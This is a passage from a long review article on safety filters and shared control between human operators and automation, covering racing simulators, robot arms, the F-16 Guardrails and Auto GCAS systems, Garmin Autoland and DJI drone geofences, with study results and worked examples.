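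Eye tracking showed that the analysts looked at their display as much with Collision Avoidance as with the Waypoint behaviour. They looked at it more when there were more ships, but their answers did not improve. An analyst can look at the display without noticing that the aircraft is flying towards the wrong ship.

A better test would pause the flight and ask the analysts the same questions under both behaviours. It would also make the filter fail at planned moments, with and without a warning, and measure how quickly each analyst responded. If most analysts reacted promptly to a warning but missed failures that came without one, the designers would know that the display was more to blame than the analysts' trust.

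Trust did fall after failures, as participants who had experienced one said in interviews. Most participants said that in real life they would leave general navigation to the autopilot but would hesitate to trust it close to hostile ships. The researchers see this as sensible calibration, but learning it through failures is risky because the first failure on a real mission might destroy the aircraft.

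### A barrier that follows the analyst's gaze

In a later study, *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions*, Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the time lost to the filter by changing α according to where the operator is looking. α rises while the operator looks at the display, allowing the aircraft to fly faster and closer to hostile ships, and falls when the operator looks away. The highest permitted value of α is 100 times the lowest.

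Twenty-one people flew missions with this adaptive filter, with a filter fixed at the lowest value of α, and without a filter. The average mission lasted 229 seconds without a filter, 367 seconds (60% longer) with the fixed one and 241 seconds (5% longer) with the adaptive one. Both filters prevented almost all damage. Participants rated their workload highest without a filter and lowest with the fixed one.

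These results are encouraging, but they do not show that measuring attention caused the improvement. The study did not test a fixed filter with a higher α, which would also have let the aircraft fly faster and closer. If such a filter had worked equally well, eye tracking would be unnecessary. The method also assumes that an operator who is looking at the display knows what is happening, which the 2024 results give some reason to doubt. An operator absorbed in identifying one ship would loosen the barrier around all the others.

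The new study also avoided the situation in which the earlier filter had failed. The ships did not move, and the researchers chose starting positions that kept the aircraft from facing several restrictive conditions at once. Even so, the program occasionally failed when a participant chose a new waypoint while the aircraft was flying at full speed at the edge of a zone. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues expect operators to become more careful in that situation with experience. A fallback would protect them until then.

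### Telling the analyst what the aircraft is doing

The companion paper describes another behaviour, "Collaborative", in which the analyst could only request a waypoint. If the autopilot could not comply, it displayed an alert and continued its search pattern. Participants found this behaviour the most frustrating, and in interviews they complained mainly that they could not see the logic of its decisions. With Collision Avoidance, the aircraft also left the straight line to the analyst's waypoint, but it showed its intended route and still went to the waypoint. Participants liked this behaviour, apart from its failures. Agbeyibor (2024), in another presentation, reports that they appreciated keeping full authority over navigation while getting help with the weapon zones, because it let them concentrate on longer-term planning.

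The comparison does not isolate the effect of explanations, because one behaviour refused requests and the other only changed the route. A further experiment looked at information directly, and found that people working with several automated agents performed better when the agents revealed more about their actions, plans and reasoning, according to Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor*, a summary of Agbeyibor's 2025 thesis. For a safety filter, the most useful additions would be information about the zone restricting the aircraft and the route it will take instead, and an alarm when the filter can no longer find a route.

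## Racing drivers assisted by two kinds of safety filter

The analyst on the patrol aircraft chose destinations and left the flying to an autopilot. A racing driver steers and brakes directly, so a safety filter changes the driver's own commands, with no planner in between. This makes racing a good test of how an intervention feels, because drivers notice at once when the car does something they did not command.

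*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety filters with no assistance, using 83 people in a realistic racing simulator. One filter intervened only at the last moment, like the surveillance drone's shield, and the other intervened earlier and more gently. Drivers felt more in control with the earlier filter, even though it intervened more often.

### The last-resort filter and the smooth filter

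Both filters use a safety value, V, which is the smallest margin of safety the car would have from now on if it did everything possible to stay safe. The margin could be the distance to the edge of the track or to another car. If V is positive, the car can still avoid an accident. Q is the smallest margin the car would have if it first took a particular action and then did everything possible to stay safe. The policy that achieves the best margin serves as the fallback.

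The last-resort filter does not intervene until it classifies the car's state as unsafe, then hands control to the fallback. The fallback does not use the driver's input, so a driver who brakes slightly too gently gets the same correction as one who does not brake at all. Once the state is safe again, the driver regains control and may steer straight back towards the edge.

The smooth filter looks for the action closest to the driver's that meets a safety condition. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), which reuses this filter on a robot hand, states the condition as

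Q(x, u) ≥ β · Q(x, π(x)),

where x is the current state, u is the action, π(x) is the fallback action, and β is at least 0 and less than 1. The right-hand side is a fraction of the best margin still available. With β = 0.9, the driver may give up at most 10% of that margin in one time step. If 5 metres are available, at least 4.5 remain after one step and 4.05 after two. The car can approach the edge, but more and more slowly, much like the patrol aircraft near a weapon zone. A larger β makes the filter intervene earlier.

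A braking example shows why late corrections tend to be large. Suppose a car travels at 50 metres per second, must slow to 20 for a hairpin, and can brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. It needs (50² − 20²) / (2 × 10) = 105 metres. A filter that waits until then has to brake fully. One that starts 150 metres before the corner needs only 7 metres per second squared, and it can make up the difference if the driver is already braking a little. But a skilled driver who planned to brake hard at 120 metres would have made the corner without help, and the early filter would interfere anyway. (The figures are illustrative.)

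### Learning the safety value

Calculating V exactly requires a grid of possible states, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that this method does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions. Oh and colleagues also had no equations for the simulated car, so they trained a neural network to estimate the safety value by trial and error in the simulator. Neither the training nor the filter needs a model of how the car moves.

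The guarantee is weaker, however. Oh and colleagues prove that the true safety value function is a valid barrier, but the network only approximates it. The filter may let through an action that makes an accident unavoidable if the network overestimates the safety margin, and it intervenes unnecessarily if the network underestimates it. The proof therefore applies only as far as the network is accurate, and the evidence for its accuracy comes from the driving tests.

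Designers can make such a filter more cautious. The robot-hand filter predicts a range of possible safety values and averages the worst ones, so it intervenes more readily. Simulating the fallback before each action, as some runtime assurance monitors do, can restore the guarantee. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* does this for a simulated car that is always safe once it has stopped. A racing car that stops in front of other cars may not be safe, and the simulation requires a model accurate enough to predict the manoeuvre.

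### Safety, control and comfort

The researchers divided the drivers into groups of 29, 29 and 25, one for each type of assistance and one without any. Everyone drove three sessions, and the two assisted groups had their filter only in the second. The smooth filter also showed drivers how much it was changing each of their inputs.

The table compares the smooth filter with the two alternatives. "Significant" means p < 0.05 or stronger.

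| Outcome in session 2 | Compared with no assistance | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track and collisions | Fewer, significant | Fewer, not significant |
| Confidence in the car's safety | Higher, significant | Higher, not significant |
| Sense of being in control | Lower, not significant | Higher, significant |
| Measured jerkiness | No significant difference | Lower, significant |
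| Felt smoothness | Lower, not significant | Higher, significant |
| Satisfaction | Higher, significant | Higher, significant |

Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no accidents. The paper reports averages and significance levels but no standardised effect sizes, so readers can tell which differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large they are relative to the variation between drivers.

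The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of driving time, with an average change of 0.184 on the study's scale. The last-resort filter intervened during 19.7%, with an average change of 0.305. If these averages cover only the moments of intervention, the total change was about the same for both (0.303 × 0.184 = 0.056 for the smooth filter and 0.197 × 0.305 = 0.060 for the last-resort filter). Drivers apparently minded many small corrections less than fewer large ones. Counting deviations, as many shield designers do, would have favored the last-resort filter, which drivers liked less.

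However, the last-resort filter intervenes later than the smooth filter and also discards the driver's command instead of staying close to it, so the study can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of keeping part of the command. Testing the smooth filter with β set to 0 would help, because it would then wait as long as possible but still choose the safe action nearest the driver's command. If drivers liked that version as much as the original smooth filter, the last-resort filter's late timing would not be the problem. But the braking example suggests that the two effects can't be separated completely, since close to the limit the nearest safe action may be full braking.

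Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter improves safety "without compromising human agency or comfort". The results support this conclusion less firmly than they support the comparison between the two filters. Unassisted drivers reported the strongest sense of control. With groups this small, a difference must be about three-quarters of a standard deviation for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in drivers' sense of control. The study also does not establish which filter is safer.

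The drivers were also in a simulator, where a crash could not injure them. In a real car, they might welcome early corrections more, or find unexpected steering movements more alarming.

### When assistance makes people feel more in control

A safety filter can even increase the sense of control. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) had 66 people steer a simulated robot through a maze with a joystick, once with a filter and once without. The filter made the smallest change that kept the robot in its safe set. Because the robot followed known linear equations, the researchers could calculate that set in advance and guarantee safety without a learned estimate.

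With the filter, nobody hit an obstacle, and people finished significantly faster, even though the unassisted times included only collision-free driving. Participants also agreed more strongly that the robot "accurately followed my actions". The robot actually followed the joystick more exactly without the filter, carrying out every permitted command unchanged, but it was slow to change speed, so unassisted users could easily end up somewhere they had not meant to go. People may judge control by whether the machine does what they intended, even if it changes their commands.

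The study also found a sign of reliance. People who started with the filter took longer when they later drove without it than people who drove unassisted from the start, despite having had more practice. One participant described taking shorter and more aggressive routes with assistance. Someone who has learned to drive that way may be in trouble if the filter fails. Chaubey and colleagues did not test a last-resort filter, so their results don't show which kind of filter produces more reliance.

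*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes a navigation study in which one form of assistance had about the same collision rate as direct control, but participants felt much less safe with it. A designer therefore has to measure safety, perceived safety and control separately.

### A robot arm that also has a goal of its own

In the racing study, the assistance aimed only to prevent accidents. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, studied a robot arm whose software also tries to help with the task. Ten people wearing virtual-reality headsets moved a simulated arm to pick up three cubes in a cluttered space and put them in a basket. The software proposed its own position for the robot's hand, and the system took a weighted average of that position and the person's. The software had more influence when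 it agreed with the person and less when they diverged.

Averaging the person's and the software's commands can be dangerous even when each command is safe. If the person steers left around a post and the software steers right, the average goes into the post. Guler and colleagues therefore applied a safety filter, BarrierIK, to the averaged command. They compared it with a version that only penalised closeness to obstacles and one that ignored obstacles, each with and without help from the software.

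Participants split between those who preferred neither help nor obstacle avoidance and those who preferred help combined with the filter. With only ten participants, no two configurations had a statistically significant difference in overall ratings. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that an average rating can hide two groups who want different things.

The arm hit the fewest obstacles when people used the filter without help from the software. Help without the filter tended to increase collisions. The filter did not prevent all contact, because it works in small steps and approximates the safety condition at each one, so the arm can briefly touch an obstacle before it moves away. In automated runs through a shelf-like frame, the filter averaged 16.8 collisions, compared with 19.3 for the penalty and 44.1 for the version that ignored obstacles. Choosing the nearest safe action also does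 not ensure smooth motion. Combining the filter with help made the arm's joints move more jerkily, because the arm had to make detours.

### Shifting authority as danger approaches

Averaging is safer if the backup takes over completely at the limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* describes such a system, Guardrails, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested with a pilot on board a modified F-16. At each moment the aircraft carries out

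(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. The system finds the remaining margin h by simulating the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It then sets λ = e^(−bh), where b is a positive number the designer chooses.

To illustrate how control shifts, suppose b = 1, the pilot commands a roll of 20 degrees per second towards a forbidden area, and the backup commands the same rate in the opposite direction.

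| Margin h | Backup's weight λ | Resulting roll (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 18 towards the area |
| 1 | 0.37 | 5 towards the area |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 4 away from it |
| 0 | 1 | 20 away from it |

Unlike the smooth racing filter, this method also changes commands that are already safe, although the pilot's input still affects how the aircraft moves. If λ is 0.5 and the pilot commands a roll away from the area at 5 degrees per second, the aircraft rolls away at 12.5. The advantage is that the system avoids the computationally demanding search for the nearest safe command.

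The team completed 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, with the pilot deliberately trying to break the limits. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed within its limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. But when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as authority shifted back and forth. Giving the backup more weight would have reduced this, but the team prioritized the pilot's authority. The system also began to intervene rather far above the altitude floor.

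The pilot had little of that authority left at the edge of a forbidden area. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the boundary while λ was close to 1, and the aircraft hardly responded. A gradual takeover can thus leave a pilot who does not give way with almost as little control as an abrupt one. The researchers did not measure how much control the pilots felt they had, so the flights can't show whether pilots would prefer a gradual takeover to a last-moment switch.

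Switching can also account for the person's tendency to override the machine. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) estimates this tendency from earlier interventions and includes it in an optimisation problem that determines who is in control. In a test of quadrotor altitude control, this gave a lower value of the cost function than leaving either the human or the machine permanently in control. The cost function does not measure how a switch feels, but the method could help to avoid takeovers that the person would immediately reverse.

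### Operators who command goals

The racing results do not transfer directly to a person who orders a drone to watch a location. A driver can respond to a small correction with the next movement of the wheel, while the drone's operator may be looking at another aircraft. The operator also feels no jerk when the filter corrects the steering, and sees only the route and whether the order succeeds. Even if each correction to the planner's steering is tiny, thousands of them could bring the drone to the wrong place.

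*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It studied people supervising a simulated telepresence robot as it drove itself to a goal. The robot could not detect pools of toxic waste, so the user had to guide it around them, with a one-second delay in the controls. In one version, the user indicated a shift to the left or right and the planner found a new path on that side. In the other, the user pressed a button and drove manually for a while. Twenty people tried both versions, and another twenty did so while also looking for animals.

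The two versions did equally well on workload, completion time and avoiding the waste. Ratings of felt control were 5.3 for guiding the planner and 5.1 for switching in the first experiment, and 5.45 and 5.65 in the second. Preferences split 9 to 11 in the first experiment and 10 to 10 in the second. The racing study could only report that some differences were not significant, but Kalliokoski and colleagues also calculated how well the data supported there being no difference. The data on felt control were about five times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one.

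This could mean that abrupt changes of authority matter less to people who guide a planner. But the users here chose when to switch, whereas the last-resort filter took control from the driver without being asked. An operator who sets goals might react just as badly to a takeover they did not request.

An earlier version of the telepresence robot let users influence its motion directly, but it went back to its own path as soon as they let go, and users complained of "fighting against the robot". In the new version, the user's input changes how the planner scores possible paths, so it still affects the robot's motion after the user lets go. A safety filter that corrects a planner's steering without passing the correction back to the planner can cause the same kind of conflict between the two programs.

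The reason for intervening early still holds when nobody feels the steering. The closer a drone is to a forbidden area, the fewer safe routes remain, so a late correction may force it to turn back when an earlier one would have taken it around the edge. Gradual correction is possible only if the system has options between obeying and refusing. The surveillance drone can fly a slightly different curve, but when it must choose between waypoints 12 and 15, there is no intermediate choice.

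## Automatic ground collision avoidance in aircraft

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. It accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019. At the last moment before a crash becomes unavoidable, the system takes over, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. It is a last-resort filter, the type that drivers liked less in the racing simulator, but losing the sense of control is not a concern when the pilot is unconscious.

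Older systems only warned the pilot. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and so many alarms were false that pilots soon ignored them or switched them off, as Hook, Urban and colleagues recount in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025). Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues argued in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) that accident rates would fall much further only if the system also flew the aircraft out of danger.

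### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS follows the basic pattern of runtime assurance, with the pilot in place of the complex planner. While the pilot flies, the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery at that moment. It compares this path with an onboard digital terrain map that has a safety buffer added above the ground. As long as the recovery path stays above the buffer, the system does not intervene, even if the pilot is diving at a mountain. When the path is about to touch the buffer, the system starts the recovery. In the F-16, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g.

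The strength of the pull determines how long the system can wait. An aircraft pulling out of a dive loses a height of roughly

h = v²(1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1)g),

where v is its speed, θ is the dive angle, n is the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. Suppose an F-16 dives at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. It loses about 137 metres in a 5 g recovery and 547 metres in a 2 g recovery. Since it descends 100 metres every second, the gentler recovery has to start about four seconds earlier. In those four seconds, an alert pilot might have pulled up anyway. (The figures are illustrative, and they leave out the time needed to roll level.)

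Autopilots in light aircraft generally command less than 2 g. These aircraft fly slowly enough to lose little height in a pull-up, but they may be unable to outclimb a steep slope. NASA's version for light aircraft therefore considers three recoveries: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. Under a rule engineers call "last man standing", the pilot keeps control as long as at least one recovery would clear the terrain. When only one is left and it is about to stop being enough to clear the terrain, the system flies it.

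The rule delays the intervention as long as possible, but it leaves the aircraft no other escape route if the prediction is wrong. Hook and colleagues compared the predicted paths with those of a simulated aircraft and found that the predictions were accurate in straight climbs but less accurate in left turns. In one left turn with a 30-knot wind, the aircraft strayed 200 feet further sideways than the researchers considered acceptable. A deviation like this may take an aircraft towards ground that the system never checked.

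### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki's *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2024) proposes a way for the US Federal Aviation Administration to certify Auto GCAS for light aircraft. Their team included people who had tested the system on the F-16 and F-35. The paper starts from three established principles: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the designers must first ensure that the system doesn't endanger or obstruct a pilot who is flying normally.

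An activation does harm if it creates a danger where none existed. LeClair and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX, on which a safety system caused accidents. They measure the overall effect with a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (collisions the system can't prevent + collisions it tries and fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system.

Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. Ten happen during landing, when the system is off. The system fails to prevent two of the other 90 and causes one new collision. The ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is then 13/100, or 0.13. If the system caused 80 new collisions instead of one, the ratio would still be below 1, at 0.92, but no regulator would accept it. LeClair and colleagues therefore set separate limits, adapted from those for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft.

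| Event | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Failing to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 |
| Activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 in 10,000 |
| Activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuisance activation, cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuisance activation, flying continuously low over mountains | 1 in 10 |

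Nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed, are distinct from erroneous activations, which result from a fault such as a mistake in the terrain map. An erroneous activation can endanger the aircraft if the pilot doesn't react.

The principle of not interfering also affects when the system takes over. Military test teams regard a dive as high risk when the pilot has less than 2.5 seconds left to start a recovery, and below 1.5 seconds they require an automatic system. For an unaware civilian pilot, LeClair and colleagues consider an activation acceptable when 4 to 10 seconds remain. Their general criterion is that the system must fail to clear the terrain less often than an average pilot would from the moment it takes over. An imperfect system can meet this criterion because the pilot's own chances are poor by then.

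The pilot must also be able to disconnect the system at once, since some activations will be wrong. The F-16 has an override too. EAA's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018) describes the F-16 system as locking the pilot's controls during the recovery, but the lock can't be complete, because a student pilot was able to add to the system's pull in one rescue that Lockheed Martin describes. The student had passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and woke up after the system had rolled the diving aircraft upright, then pulled harder than the system.

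LeClair and colleagues leave open how a recovery in a light aircraft should end. The autopilot could return control to the pilot, stay on until the pilot switches it off, or go back to what it was doing before. Returning control is fine if the pilot was only distracted, but if the pilot is unconscious, the aircraft could descend again and the system would have to rescue it repeatedly.

### The record of saves

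The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Earlier totals were lower, including those in Air & Space Forces Magazine and in a Lockheed Martin post reproduced by Defence Blog.

| Date | Aircraft | Pilots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, early | Not given | 4 | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
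| May 2020 | 9 | 10 | Defence Blog |
| 2021 | Not given | 11 | A report cited by Hook and colleagues |
| Undated, after May 2020 | 11 | 12 | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Undated, after May 2020 | 12 | 13 | Lockheed Martin |

The two latest totals differ by one aircraft and one pilot, so Lockheed Martin's total probably includes one more rescue. In every source that gives both numbers, there is one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the F-16s had two people on board.

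The absence of crashes is stronger evidence than the number of saves, because some of these pilots might have recovered by themselves. According to Hook and colleagues, no aircraft with the system had flown into terrain while under control by 2021. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such accidents.

The US Navy will begin installing Auto GCAS on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 and then asked the US Air Force to speed up its work on the system, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Israel's F-16s will receive the system soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

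### A version for light aircraft

General aviation, the part of civil aviation that includes private and training flights, has a much worse safety record than airlines. Between 2000 and 2019, it accounted for 62% of US flying hours but more than 95% of deaths. Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of general aviation's fatal accidents and save about 110 lives a year. The FAA funded their evaluation of NASA's version on the Cessna 172, a popular small aircraft.

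To measure how often the system prevented a crash, they simulated 64,493 flights over 2,500 square miles of southern California. Each started with a random position, speed, bank angle and wind, and an autopilot steered the aircraft towards the ground. The system intervened 49,804 times, and 771 of these interventions ended in a crash, a protection rate of 98.45%. Many of the failures happened in the mountains at speeds close to stalling. Climbing right turns succeeded in 98.8% of cases and left turns in 96.6%, which fits the less accurate predictions for left turns.

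The rate counts every intervention that didn't end in a crash as a success, even if the aircraft would have missed the ground anyway. It excludes flights on which the system would have intervened at the very start, because the researchers considered those unfair tests. Most interventions left a comfortable gap between the aircraft and the terrain, which is good for protection but suggests that the system often acted earlier than necessary.

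### Pilots who approach the ground on purpose

The same researchers then replayed 8,241 recorded flight segments from Cessna 172s through the system. The segments were flown in the Los Angeles area from January to April 2021 and totaled about 3,377 hours. The system would have intervened at least once in 34% of the segments and 6,757 times overall, or twice per flight hour. Even the most generous limit that LeClair and colleagues propose is one nuisance activation in ten hours, for continuous low flight over mountains.

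Most of the interventions happened near runways. Student pilots often practise touch-and-go landings, in which they touch or fly low over the runway, climb away, circle round and repeat. The system predicts paths and compares them with terrain, so it cannot directly distinguish a landing from the start of a crash. NASA's engineers had therefore marked a rectangle around each recorded runway and made the system inactive inside it. In the March data, this reduced interventions from 3,482 to 1,819.

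Many of the remaining interventions occurred just outside a rectangle, as the aircraft descended towards the runway. In other cases, errors in the recorded position placed an aircraft beside the runway when it was on it. One pilot practised emergency landings away from any recorded runway, and the system would have intervened as soon as the aircraft took off again. A recovery at such a moment could itself be dangerous, because the aircraft is low and slow and the pilot isn't expecting the manoeuvre.

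About 4% of the flight segments had five or more interventions, and the published percentages imply that these segments produced over 40% of all interventions. A flying school would therefore have much more trouble with the system than a pilot travelling between two airports.

The 34% nuisance rate is only a rough estimate. The researchers judged that several interventions during emergency-landing practice were warranted. The recordings contained no bank angles or local winds, so the team estimated the angles from the flight path and ignored the wind. In a few cases the recorded altitude dropped to almost zero within seconds, plainly an error. The researchers also couldn't tell from the replay how a flight would have continued after the first intervention.

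Flight tests gave a more favourable impression. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations with an earlier version of NASA's software in 53 flights, including low flights and flights near airports. But these flights totalled only 61 hours. Showing with 95% confidence that nuisance activations occur less than once per 1,000 hours would require about 3,000 hours of testing without one.

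Such low rates matter because real emergencies are rare. General aviation had about 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019. If the system could prevent 26% of them, it would prevent one roughly every 390,000 hours. At two interventions per hour, pilots would experience about 780,000 interventions for every fatal accident prevented. Even at one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours, they would experience about 390. Most private pilots would therefore experience only interventions they didn't need, and would be tempted to switch the system off.

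Hook and colleagues suggest switching the system off within a set distance of any airstrip. This would prevent many needless interventions, but it would also remove protection against hitting a hill near the runway at night. Some aircraft could use the landing gear as a signal instead, since a pilot who lowers the wheels probably means to land, but almost all Cessna 172s have wheels that are always down. Pilots could also tell the system about a practice landing in advance, although anyone who forgot to cancel the message would fly without protection.

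### Several monitors and a ranking of harms

NASA has also extended the system to drones through its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture. This has separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and the boundaries of the permitted area, and another that arranges a forced landing. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, argue that several simple monitors are easier to verify than one that covers everything.

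The first version of ASTM F3269, the industry standard for runtime assurance, appeared in 2017 and grew out of this work. Its architecture is the basic pattern of monitor, switch and backup, with an input manager that supplies the monitor with sensor data. Hook and Skoog make four changes:

- Several monitors replace the single one, so the switch needs more than two positions.
- An integrity manager replaces the input manager. It checks the system's own health and whether the sensor readings are consistent with one another.
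- The monitors only request a manoeuvre. Separate software translates the request into commands for the drone's existing autopilot.
- A second switch deals with failing sensors or equipment, so that the safety monitors can still work in an emergency.

When there are several monitors, two of them can request incompatible manoeuvres. Each request therefore specifies the consequence of ignoring it, and a component called the "moral compass" selects the request with the most serious consequence. Human safety ranks first, followed by damage to property and then the mission.

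Suppose a drone is flying along the edge of its permitted area when its terrain monitor signals a right turn that would avoid a hill but cross the boundary. The drone should turn if only empty land lies beyond, because hitting the hill would be worse. But if the turn would take it into the path of an airliner, it should stay inside the boundary, even if that means losing the drone.

The ranking is simple to apply when the consequences are certain, but usually they are only possible. Crossing the boundary might have a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, while staying inside would almost certainly destroy the drone. A ranking that ignored probabilities would always sacrifice the drone. The designer must decide how likely an injury has to be before it takes precedence, much as the designer of a probabilistic shield must choose a risk limit.

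Under this ranking, the aircraft follows an operator's order only when no monitor is triggered. The architecture also includes a replanner that can choose another route during the flight, so an override doesn't necessarily end the mission. When the same software flies an aircraft with a pilot on board, the ranking is no longer binding, because the pilot can cancel any override and put the mission first.

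### Who has the last word

IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants pilots to be able to instantly override or disengage any automated system that influences an aircraft's flight path, speed or energy, and to retain ultimate authority. Auto GCAS exists for situations in which the pilot can't exercise that authority, so it seems to conflict with IFALPA's position.

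The difficult case for automatic recovery is a pilot who is awake but wrong. A disoriented pilot in cloud may believe the aircraft is climbing when it is diving, mistake the recovery for a malfunction and switch it off. An unconscious pilot can't cancel the recovery, so a system with an off switch can still save them.

The value of the off switch therefore depends on what the pilot can see. In clear daylight, according to LeClair and colleagues, a pilot is likely to recognise an erroneous activation and correct it, even quite close to the ground. In cloud, the pilot first has to check the instruments, and there may not be time. The switch is thus least reliable when disorientation is most likely, but without it pilots could not override the system when the terrain map is wrong.

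LeClair and colleagues keep the switch but try to prevent mistaken cancellations. They want the system to show that a recovery is about to start and to announce it with a sound quite unlike normal autopilot messages. If the pilot disconnects the system, the visual warning should stay on while the terrain is a threat. These measures are sensible, but nobody can judge whether they are enough from the record of saves, which doesn't include recoveries that pilots cancelled.

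### Conscious pilots and Garmin Autoland

A landing near Denver on 20 December 2025 raised a different problem, because the pilots could have cancelled Garmin's Emergency Autoland but chose not to. The system selects an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. Passengers can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it can also start by itself. The Air Current describes the December landing as the system's first successful use in a real emergency.

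A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. An automatic descent began, and Autoland then took over. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport while announcing over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. But the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said both pilots had put on oxygen masks immediately and were conscious. It said they left Autoland on because the situation was complex, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current published its account.

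The FAA certified Autoland for use when the pilot can't fly the aircraft. Without a pilot, a safe landing is very unlikely, so almost any working system is a great improvement. For this reason, Garmin could meet lower reliability standards than those for automatic landing systems on airliners, which need two or three copies of important equipment. The flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies in which the pilot is incapacitated, although the FAA says partial incapacitation is enough.

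The argument for leaving Autoland on is weaker if the pilots can fly. Suppose Autoland lands safely 99% of the time. If the pilot is unconscious, a crash is almost certain without it. But if two capable pilots would land safely 99.9% of the time, leaving it on makes an accident ten times as likely. (These figures are illustrative, and a sudden loss of pressure might considerably reduce the pilots' own chances.) Under the criterion LeClair and colleagues propose for ground collisions, the system should have control only if it is more likely than the pilot to succeed. The King Air's pilots had to make that comparison during the emergency, with little information. Their flight manual described Autoland only in general terms and did not mention, for example, that it can't abandon a landing and try again.

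The instant cancellation that IFALPA demands would not have helped the pilots much, because they already had it. They had no way to change only part of what the system was doing. One of them radioed that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and someone else on the frequency added that they would have to cancel Autoland to switch. Garmin had designed the system to work even if nobody on board could fly, and had worried more about frightened passengers interfering. It arranged the touchscreen to keep passengers' hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. A system that kept flying but accepted instructions about the radio or the choice of airport would have served a conscious pilot better.

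Under current rules, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight even while an automatic system is flying. If the landing had failed, The Air Current argues, investigators would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for relying on Autoland, whether or not they had the information to supervise it. Garmin and the FAA are studying the case, and the FAA says it may lead to changes in training and procedures. In October 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) still reported only one recorded activation in a real emergency, so more experience will come slowly.

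## No-fly zones and forged commands in small drones

Anyone can buy a small drone and fly it towards an airport without knowing that the airspace is closed. From 2013 the Chinese company DJI, which by various estimates has 70% to 90% of the consumer market, built a geofence into its drones, a virtual boundary at which the drone stops whatever the pilot commands. No US or European regulator required it, and in 2024 and 2025 DJI replaced it with a warning that the pilot may ignore.

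### How the drones enforced a no-fly zone

A DJI drone would not take off inside a no-fly zone, according to Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*. If it reached a zone's border in flight, it slowed and hovered. If it got inside anyway, it began to land, and the pilot could only move it sideways during the descent. These zones allowed no time inside, unlike the surveillance drone's rule, which allowed two steps in the ROZ. A pilot with a good reason to enter could apply to DJI to unlock some zones.

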